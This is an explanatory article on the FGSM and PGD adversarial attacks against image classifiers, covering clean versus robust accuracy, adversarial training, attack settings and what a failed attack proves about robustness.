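# FGSM and PGD as baseline attacks: how far they agree, and how clean and robust accuracy are combined

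## Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs that a network had classified correctly, and the network then labelled every one of them an ostrich. They could find such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does much less damage. When handwritten digits had enough noise added to make them barely readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly, whereas the deliberately built examples fooled it every time. An attacker therefore has to search for adversarial examples, because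 random changes can easily miss them.

The standard baseline methods for finding adversarial examples are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. Researchers use both to test and train image classifiers. They usually report accuracy as two percentages, one for ordinary images and one for images under attack.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

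An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a class, such as "frog". The image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network uses those numbers to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The scores also depend on the network's weights, written θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

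Three collections of labelled images supply most of the results in this field:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same number of images, spread over 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in the version that classifiers compete on, has photographs from the web with one label each out of 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) counts 1,431,167 annotated images in the 2012 edition.

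A CIFAR image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A typical ImageNet classifier takes in 150,528.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how bad the network's output is when the correct class is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

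Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input x. For a CIFAR image, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per input value. If the entry for the red channel of some pixel is +2, then raising that red value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the entry is negative, lowering the value raises the loss. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes this list efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. However, the gradient only describes the loss very near x and can be wrong a short distance away.

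### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Without a limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. The perturbation budget ε therefore limits how much any single input value may change. If δ is the list of changes, the altered image is x + δ. The set S of allowed perturbations contains every δ whose entries lie between −ε and +ε and which keeps the values of x + δ between 0 and 1.

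The bound ε limits the ℓ∞ norm of δ, which is the largest absolute value among its entries. The allowed images form an "ℓ∞ ball" around x, which is actually a box because each of the 3,072 values can vary independently within its own interval.

The usual budget for CIFAR images is 8/255. Computers store each colour value as one byte, a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest step the file can record and 8/255 is eight such steps. A pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. One with a red value of 3 may go up to 11 but only down to 0, because the image has to remain valid. The same rule applies separately to the green and blue values.

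A change of 8/255 is small for any one value, but the attacker can change every value at once. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the image by about 1.74 in straight-line (Euclidean) distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, also ranks models under a straight-line limit of 0.5.

Croce and colleagues use thresholds of 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. These come from earlier work and were chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the box. A picture of a frog still shows a frog after each pixel value changes by at most eight steps, so a different answer counts as the classifier's error.

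The box only roughly approximates "looks the same to a person", though. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 8/255 without anyone noticing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of limit a highly restricted model of real threats. They still defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. However, robustness inside the box gives no assurance about changes outside it.

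The budget limits what the attacker may do, but attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Computing the input gradient directly requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is a white-box attacker. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks in their basic form. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks broadly, as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical and acknowledges that the white-box assumptions are very strong, but researchers make them to test against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge also survives one with less. Surviving a poorly informed attacker is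 only weak evidence that a defence would survive a well-informed one.

### Clean accuracy and true robust accuracy

Take a test set of n images x₁, …, xₙ with correct classes y₁, …, yₙ, and write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets right:

C = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

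True robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change:

A = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S ]

The important word is "every". An image on which the classifier withstands a billion perturbations and fails on one more contributes nothing to A.

A can never exceed C. S includes δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, so if the classifier gets an image right under every δ in S, it also gets the clean image right. Every image that counts towards A therefore counts towards C.

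Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten test images right when they are clean, and five of those eight stay right under every allowed change. Then C = 80% and A = 50%. Of the five images not counted in A, the classifier got two wrong when they were clean, and the other three have an adversarial example in their box. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express the same split in terms of errors. Robust error equals natural error (mistakes on clean inputs) plus boundary error (correctly classified inputs that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary). In this example, the robust error of 50% is the sum of 20% natural error and 30% boundary error.

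The two images that were misclassified from the start often cause confusion. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input. The choice doesn't affect A, because a misclassified clean image counts as an error either way. It matters when reporting the share of initially correct images that survive the attack, which in this example is five out of eight, or 62.5%, not 50%.

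Clean and robust accuracy are points on one curve, which plots accuracy against the attack budget ε. For each image, let d be the size of the smallest change that produces an error, with d = 0 if the clean image is already wrong. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines true robust accuracy at budget ε as the share of images with d greater than ε. This equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows. If the ten images have distances of 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 steps of 1/255, accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 70% at 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

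How fast robust accuracy falls as ε grows varies from model to model, and the curves of two models can cross, so the more robust model at 8/255 can be the less robust one at 16/255. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget away from RobustBench's reference value on ImageNet, all ten models they ranked moved by at least two places. A robust accuracy reported without its ε is close to meaningless, and even with its ε it describes only one point on the curve.

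Nobody can compute A for a large network by checking every point in the box. Even if values can change only in whole-number steps, a CIFAR image at 8/255 has up to 17 options for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants. Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Papers instead report measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after a particular attack. Any error in this figure is an overestimate of A.

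Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report an undefended network (one trained only on clean data) with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. They used AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that has become the standard test. Since AutoAttack found an error for every image, the network's true robust accuracy is also 0%.

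Models built to resist attacks do far better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the two accuracies over the robust models on RobustBench, which date from 2018 to 2024 in the CIFAR-10 group:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

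The ImageNet row isn't directly comparable with the others because its perturbation budget is half as large. Individual models also vary widely around the averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack.

A small gap between clean and robust accuracy does not by itself make a classifier good. A classifier that answers "frog" for every image has a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, because each class makes up a tenth of the test set. Its robust accuracy is also 10%, because no perturbation can change its answer.

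### Adversarial training

Most of the models in that table owe their robustness to adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work starts from. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere in its box:

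min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula has two nested parts. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: choose weights for which even that worst loss is low. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, an attack constructs perturbed versions against the current weights, and then one ordinary training step lowers the loss on those perturbed versions. The next batch faces slightly different weights, so the attack has to start over. (This is also why the method is expensive.)

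The formula uses loss, while A counts errors, and the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause an error, even where another perturbation would. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the nine others, the prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, the prediction is wrong, but the loss is lower, at 0.80.

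However, a loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. If the true inner maximum for an image is below that value, no adversarial example exists in its box. This is what Mądry and colleagues mean when they say that a low adversarial loss amounts to a guarantee.

The guarantee needs the true maximum of the loss, but in a deep network the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input. FGSM is a quick, rough attempt at this inner problem, and PGD is a slower, more thorough one. There is no proof that either finds the highest peak. What, then, does a failed attack establish about a model? And if the two attacks often return different numbers, do they still rank a set of models in the same order?

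Even with perfect attacks, it could still be unclear which of two models is better. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with many methods. Plain PGD training gave 85.35% clean accuracy and 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack. A variant that averages the weights over the course of training gave 82.36% and 50.49%. Neither model is better on both accuracies, so ranking them requires deciding how much a point of robust accuracy is worth in points of clean accuracy.

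## The two attacks, step by step

FGSM and PGD both search the box around an image by following the input gradient. FGSM computes this gradient once and takes a single step that uses the whole perturbation budget, while PGD takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one.

### Deriving FGSM

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean image x, with one entry gᵢ for each of the n input values. Very close to x, the loss changes almost in proportion to the perturbation:

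L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Goodfellow and colleagues obtained FGSM by treating this linear approximation as if it held throughout the box, and then finding the δ that makes the right-hand side largest. This is easy, because each δᵢ appears in only one term and the box lets every value vary on its own. A problem with n unknowns therefore splits into n problems with one unknown each. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. (Where gᵢ is zero the choice makes no difference, and the formula leaves the value alone.) Together these choices give the attack:

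x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

If the approximation were exact, the loss would rise by ε · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and no perturbation in the box could raise it more.

For pixel values near black or white, the formula can produce an invalid value, so implementations clip the result. The argument still holds after clipping, because each value ends up at the best point of its interval.

The sign function ignores the sizes of the gradient entries, so a value whose gradient entry is 0.001 moves exactly as far as one whose entry is 5. This follows from the shape of the limit. In a box, moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so every value may as well move the full distance. Under a limit on straight-line distance, moving one value further leaves less room for the others, and the best perturbation for the linear approximation is proportional to the gradient.

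### When one step is the best possible attack

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM is exact. Such a model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and picks the first class if s is positive and the second if it is negative. Suppose the first class is correct. The loss is not a linear function of the input, but it always rises as the score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. That perturbation subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. The score then falls by

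ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

FGSM makes the same changes, because at every input the gradient of the loss has the opposite sign to the weight.

A linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0 gives the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) a score of 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6, so it picks the first class. With ε = 0.2, FGSM changes the input to (0.3, 0.8, 0.2). The score falls by 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 to 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the label flips. This is the only one of the box's eight corners where the label changes, because the next most damaging corner lowers the score by only 0.5.

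Goodfellow and colleagues note that if the weights have an average size of m, the attack can shift the score by ε · m · n, where n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with n, even though no single input moves by more than ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, it is about 0.96 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image and about 47 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image. Random noise shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every CIFAR value moves up or down by 8/255 at random and all the weights have a size of 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.017, or 55 times smaller than under FGSM.

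Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Since FGSM is the best possible attack on this model, the model's true robust accuracy at that budget is about 1%.

PGD therefore cannot do better than FGSM on a linear model. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) provides a recent check. Its models predict from 45,222 census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacks could change six numerical inputs, such as age and weekly working hours. Rivas and Frank rescaled these inputs to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. They attacked a logistic regression and a neural network with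 one hidden layer of 64 units, both trained on clean data only, and averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Attack | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | FGSM | 0.9040 | 0.8643 | 0.8156 | 0.7580 |
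| Logistic regression | PGD | 0.9040 | 0.8643 | 0.8156 | 0.7580 |
| Small neural network | FGSM | 0.9111 | 0.8645 | 0.8046 | 0.7321 |
| Small neural network | PGD | 0.9111 | 0.8645 | 0.8044 | 0.7314 |

The logistic regression has the same AUC under both attacks to four decimal places, as the algebra predicts. The PGD attack here starts at a random point and takes ten steps of ε/5. These add up to 2ε, just enough to move an input from one end of its interval to the other, so PGD can always reach the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. If the two rows had differed, the settings or the code would have been wrong, so a linear model is an easy way to test a new PGD implementation.

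On the neural network, PGD is only slightly stronger than FGSM. At ε = 0.3, PGD flips 18.64% of the initially correct predictions and FGSM flips 18.58%. Networks of this kind are piecewise linear, and with one small hidden layer and six movable inputs, the gradient's signs probably seldom change inside the box. Rivas and Frank warn that close agreement doesn't prove either attack optimal. The algebra proves optimality for the logistic regression, but there is no such proof for the neural network. Six movable inputs also make a far easier case than the 3,072 in a CIFAR image.

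### Where one step overshoots

The 2014 results made neural networks look nearly as vulnerable as linear models. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a then-current type of network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images that Goodfellow and colleagues made, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but they had rescaled the inputs, so this ε isn't comparable with 8/255. These networks had no added defence. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that neural networks behave largely linearly, and noted that designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train.

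The success of FGSM shows that the loss usually rises along the FGSM direction, but not that it keeps rising all the way to the edge of the box or that no better perturbation exists. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier at budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. At the smallest budget, FGSM cut accuracy by half. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to 32/255, although the perturbation had become 16 times as large. If the loss had been linear, each of these increases in ε would have added to the damage. Beyond 32/255 accuracy fell towards zero, but by then the perturbation was destroying the picture for people too.

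An example with a single input value shows what can go wrong. Let d be the perturbation, let the box be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

L(d) = 3d − 4d²

The slope of this curve is 3 − 8d, so at the clean input, d = 0, the slope is 3. FGSM uses only the sign of this slope and jumps to d = 1, where the loss is 3 − 4 = −1. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative, but only the shape of the curve matters here.) The loss at the clean input was 0, so the attack has lowered it, which helps the model. The slope at d = 0 gave the right direction, but FGSM went far past the curve's peak at d = 0.375.

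### PGD as a procedure

PGD avoids this kind of overshoot by moving a shorter distance and then computing the gradient again. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the box, by adding to each input value a random number between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by the step size α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
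4. Project the result back into the box: if a value has left its allowed interval, set it to the nearest end of the interval.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen number of steps, k, is complete.
6. Optionally, restart from another random point and run the whole procedure again, r times in all.
7. Keep the best result. In a test of robust accuracy, an image counts as correct only if every run fails to change its label.

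Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which Π stands for the projection and xᵗ for the image after t steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Suppose PGD is changing one red value in an image. The clean value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, all in units of 1/255, so the value may range from 112 to 128. A random start puts it at 125, and a positive gradient entry moves it to 127. If the next entry is also positive, the value goes to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the entry then turns negative because the other 3,071 values have changed, the value goes back down to 126, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

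The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing because the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to gradient descent on the negative of the loss. The iterative part is also older than the name. Kurakin and colleagues had already applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step, clipping the image after each one, and called this the "basic iterative method". Their version used a single run starting at the clean image. Other papers call it I-FGSM, and some also call it PGD.

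On the curve L(d) = 3d − 4d², PGD with a step size of 0.25, starting from d = 0, goes like this:

- At d = 0 the slope is 3, so the attack moves up to d = 0.25, where the loss is 0.5.
- At d = 0.25 the slope is 1, so it moves up to d = 0.5, where the loss is again 0.5.
- At d = 0.5 the slope is −1, so it moves back down to d = 0.25, and from then on it alternates between the two points.

PGD has reached a loss of 0.5, compared with −1 for FGSM. The true maximum is 0.5625, at d = 0.375, but this run cannot reach it, however many steps it takes. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes how a fixed step size also restricts PGD to a discrete set of options on real networks. The set depends on the starting point. A run that starts at d = −0.8 climbs to 0.2 and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.45, with losses of 0.44 and 0.54. Keeping the better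 of the two runs raises the result to 0.54.

Real networks behave in a broadly similar way. Mądry and colleagues traced the loss along straight lines from a few CIFAR-10 images to their FGSM and PGD versions. Close to the clean image, the loss sometimes rose faster towards the FGSM version, as expected, because FGSM picks the direction that increases the loss fastest for a very small move. At the edge of the box, the PGD version always had the higher loss.

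The headline results of 2017 came from a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained one copy on clean images and another with PGD:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a small random move | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The undefended network keeps about a third of its accuracy under FGSM but almost none under 20 steps of PGD. The small random move makes FGSM stronger against the undefended network and weaker against the defended one. This is probably because the move uses part of the budget, which weakens the attack when the gradient at the clean image already points the right way, while the move helps when it doesn't.

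The 45.8% was a notable result in 2017, but the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data does far better, even under AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD-20.

### What the extra steps cost

An attack's compute can be measured in gradient computations, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM uses one per image, and PGD with k steps and r runs uses k × r. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, FGSM therefore uses 10,000 and a single run of PGD-20 uses 200,000. The heaviest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, uses 2,000 per image, or 20 million for a test set of 10,000. In adversarial training, a seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to the one used for each weight update.

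A tester can save much of this computation by stopping as soon as an image's label changes. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network, at a budget of 4/255 and a step size of ε/4. Even on defended networks, most of the images that PGD can break need relatively few steps. The images that survive take the most computation, because ordinary PGD runs every step on them. The paper proposes stopping a run when the attack lands on exactly the same point a second time, as it did in the example above, because every later step would repeat the same loop. On several ImageNet models, this method often needed about a tenth of the usual number of steps.

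### What the name "PGD" leaves open

The name "PGD-20" specifies only the number of steps. *Torchattacks* (2020), a widely used software library of attacks, has four settings for PGD: the budget, the step size, the number of steps and whether to start at random. The tester also has to choose the number of restarts, the loss to maximise and which wrong class, if any, to aim for. Each of these choices can change the robust accuracy measured for the same model.

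**Step size.** A run of k steps of size α can move a value by at most k × α, so an attack that starts from the clean image needs k × α ≥ ε to reach the edge of the box. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) includes this condition in its definition of the iterative attack. From a random start, a value may begin at one end of its interval and have to reach the other, which requires k × α ≥ 2ε. Both bounds are minimums, because any step that reverses an earlier one reduces the net movement. Steps that are too large cause the same overshoot as in FGSM.

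*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), on classifiers for computer security, shows what happens when the condition fails. An earlier study by the same authors had found PGD weaker than FGSM, and reviewers questioned the result. When the authors varied the step size, PGD was weakest at 0.01, grew stronger with larger steps, and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. The paper treats the problem as specific to standardised tables of data. That seems too narrow, since ten steps of 0.01 cannot move any value by more than 0.10, in a table or a photograph. The paper's advice to set the step size anew for each budget is sound for images too.

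Adding steps or restarts to PGD can only help if the tester keeps the best result, but the gains usually shrink quickly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found that the average loss rose early in 20-step runs and then levelled off, on both undefended and adversarially trained models. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers.

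An average can hide the few images that still matter, however. This is how the accuracy of a single PGD-trained MNIST network depended on the attack, at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

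Any of the four PGD rows could validly be reported as this network's PGD accuracy, but they span 3.9 points, or 390 of the 10,000 test images. Two papers that used different rows could easily disagree about which of two similar models is more robust.

When every model faces the same attack, restarts seem to have less effect on how the models compare. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two versions of the attention mechanism in transformer networks. Three random restarts raised the attack's success rate, but the same version remained more vulnerable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 networks by a measure computed from ten-step PGD, once with one restart and once with five. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

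In that paper's main tests, "PGD-10×5" means five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10. Each image therefore goes through ten runs and 100 gradient computations, twice as many as a reader would expect from the label. The tester then adds the FGSM perturbation to the candidates and keeps the most damaging one. This takes one more gradient computation and ensures that the reported PGD result is never weaker than FGSM.

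PGD usually maximises cross-entropy as a proxy for changing the label. An attack can instead reduce the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which becomes negative exactly when the label changes. On the wide CIFAR-10 network from 2017, the choice hardly mattered: a 30-step attack with a margin-type loss left 46.8% accuracy, and PGD-20 with cross-entropy left 45.8%. It can matter much more on other models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, name a poor step size and problems with the loss as two causes of PGD's failures, and they built AutoAttack partly to remove both.

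**Target class.** The standard attack moves away from the correct class and accepts any error. On ImageNet this often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried moving towards the class that the network considers least likely. The attacker puts that class into the loss and steps downhill instead of uphill. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give figures for an undefended ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of about 78%:

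| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least-likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps, away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At 16/255, giving the iterative attack a target class lowers accuracy from 25.9% to 0.7%. FGSM left accuracy between 31% and 37% on ImageNet, so on this network the extra steps reduced accuracy only a little further until the attack also had a target.

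### Settings in published work

Published attacks differ most visibly in how far their steps can move an input. *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures the PGD accuracy of 6,466 small network designs after adversarial training. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) measures it for the same designs after ordinary training. The table compares the attacks from both papers with the others in this section. The last column gives the number of steps times the step size, as a multiple of the budget.

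| Source and use | Budget ε | Steps × step size | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, test on ImageNet | 8/255 (one of several) | 10 × 1/255 | 1.25 ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, training on MNIST | 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33 ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, training on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 × 2/255 | 1.75 ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest test on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20 × 2/255 | 5 ε |
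| Jung and colleagues, test | up to 8/255 | 40 × ε/30 | 1.33 ε |
| Wu and colleagues, training | 8/255 | 7 × 2/255 | 1.75 ε |
| Wu and colleagues, test | 3/255 and 8/255 | 20 × ε/8 | 2.5 ε |
| Rivas and Frank, training | 0.3 (nominal) | 10 × 0.01 | 0.33 ε |
| Rivas and Frank, test | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10 × ε/5 | 2 ε |

Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, so they can move in only one direction, and their allowed interval is ε wide instead of 2ε. Even from a random start, a total distance of 1.33 ε therefore restricts the attack less than it would if these pixels could move in both directions.

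Jung and colleagues used the default settings of the attack library Foolbox and report the step size as 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033. Foolbox treats this number as a fraction of the budget ε, so each step is a thirtieth of the budget. As an absolute step, it would be larger than their largest budget, 8/255 (about 0.031). Their formula also starts at the clean image and moves towards the least-likely class, whereas standard PGD starts at a random point and moves away from the correct class. PGD accuracies at 8/255 from their data and from Wu and colleagues therefore come from different attacks as well as differently trained networks.

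The training attack of Rivas and Frank is the only one in the table that cannot reach the edge of its box. It starts at the clean input and takes ten steps of 0.01, so no input can move by more than 0.10, although the nominal budget is 0.3. In the three-weight example above, a full attack at ε = 0.3 would lower the score of 0.6 by 1.05 and flip the label, while ten steps of 0.01 would lower it by 0.35 and leave the label unchanged. Rivas and Frank acknowledge this and don't claim to have solved the inner problem at 0.3. Their test attack does cover the whole box, so the short training steps affect the model they trained but not the strength of the test.

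## What a result against a baseline attack proves

Even an attack that can reach every point of the box may miss an adversarial example, so what a high accuracy against FGSM or PGD proves depends on the job the attack was doing. Researchers call the two attacks "baselines" in three senses:

- A minimum test is one that any defence has to pass. Failing it refutes the defence, while passing it only qualifies the defence for harder tests.
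- A common yardstick is a fixed attack that everyone runs with the same settings, so that results for different models can go in one table.
- A reference method of training is what a new training method has to beat. PGD training has had this role since 2017. When Croce and colleagues examined the best entries on RobustBench, they found variants of PGD training with additions such as extra data and weight averaging.

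A paper can use one attack in its reference training method and another in its main evaluation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) uses PGD training as the reference method but evaluates mainly with AutoAttack.

### From a failed attack to a robust input

Suppose PGD-20 fails to change the label of a picture of a frog. To conclude that the classifier is robust on this picture, a tester needs three premises:

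1. Every image that the attack tried lies inside the box.
2. The classifier labelled all of them "frog".
3. If the box contained an adversarial example, the attack would have tried one.

The tester can measure the perturbations to check that they stay within the limit, and rerun the classifier to check that it misclassifies the perturbed images. It is harder to establish that the attack finds a misclassified image whenever one exists within the limit. This is true of FGSM on a linear model with two classes, but nobody has proved it for deep networks, and one run of PGD-20 tries only about 20 of the roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images within the limit.

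An attack that tries so few images can still work, since FGSM needs only one on a linear model. But the gradient has to lead towards the errors, and whether it does depends on the classifier as well as the attack. A change to the classifier can therefore make the third premise false without making the classifier any more robust.

Finding one allowed change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it proves that the classifier isn't robust at that image, however crude the attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this as an asymmetry in which an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

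Over a whole test set, the asymmetry becomes an inequality. Every image that an attack breaks is a real failure, and some of the surviving images may be failures too. For any attack, therefore,

A ≤ measured robust accuracy

In the earlier example of ten images, five were robust, three had an adversarial example in their box, and two were wrong from the start. If two attacks each break only one of the three, and not the same one, each gives a measured accuracy of 70%. Counting an image as correct only when it survives both attacks lowers the figure to 60%, closer to the true 50%. Adding an attack in this way never loosens the bound, even if the attack is weak.

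Upper bounds are less useful for comparing models. A model with a measured robust accuracy of 55% may be less robust than one with 50%, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for 15% of the test inputs on the first model and only 1% on the second. The comparison is reliable only if the attack misses about as many on both models.

Certification methods give a lower bound on A by proving, for particular images, that no adversarial example exists. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of RobustBench because they are often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification.

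### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found a case in which the inference fails in plain sight. They trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples and then tested it with FGSM:

| | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

The network seems to be more accurate under attack than on clean images. True robust accuracy cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 76.6%, so the FGSM figure at 8/255 is at least 12.1 points too high.

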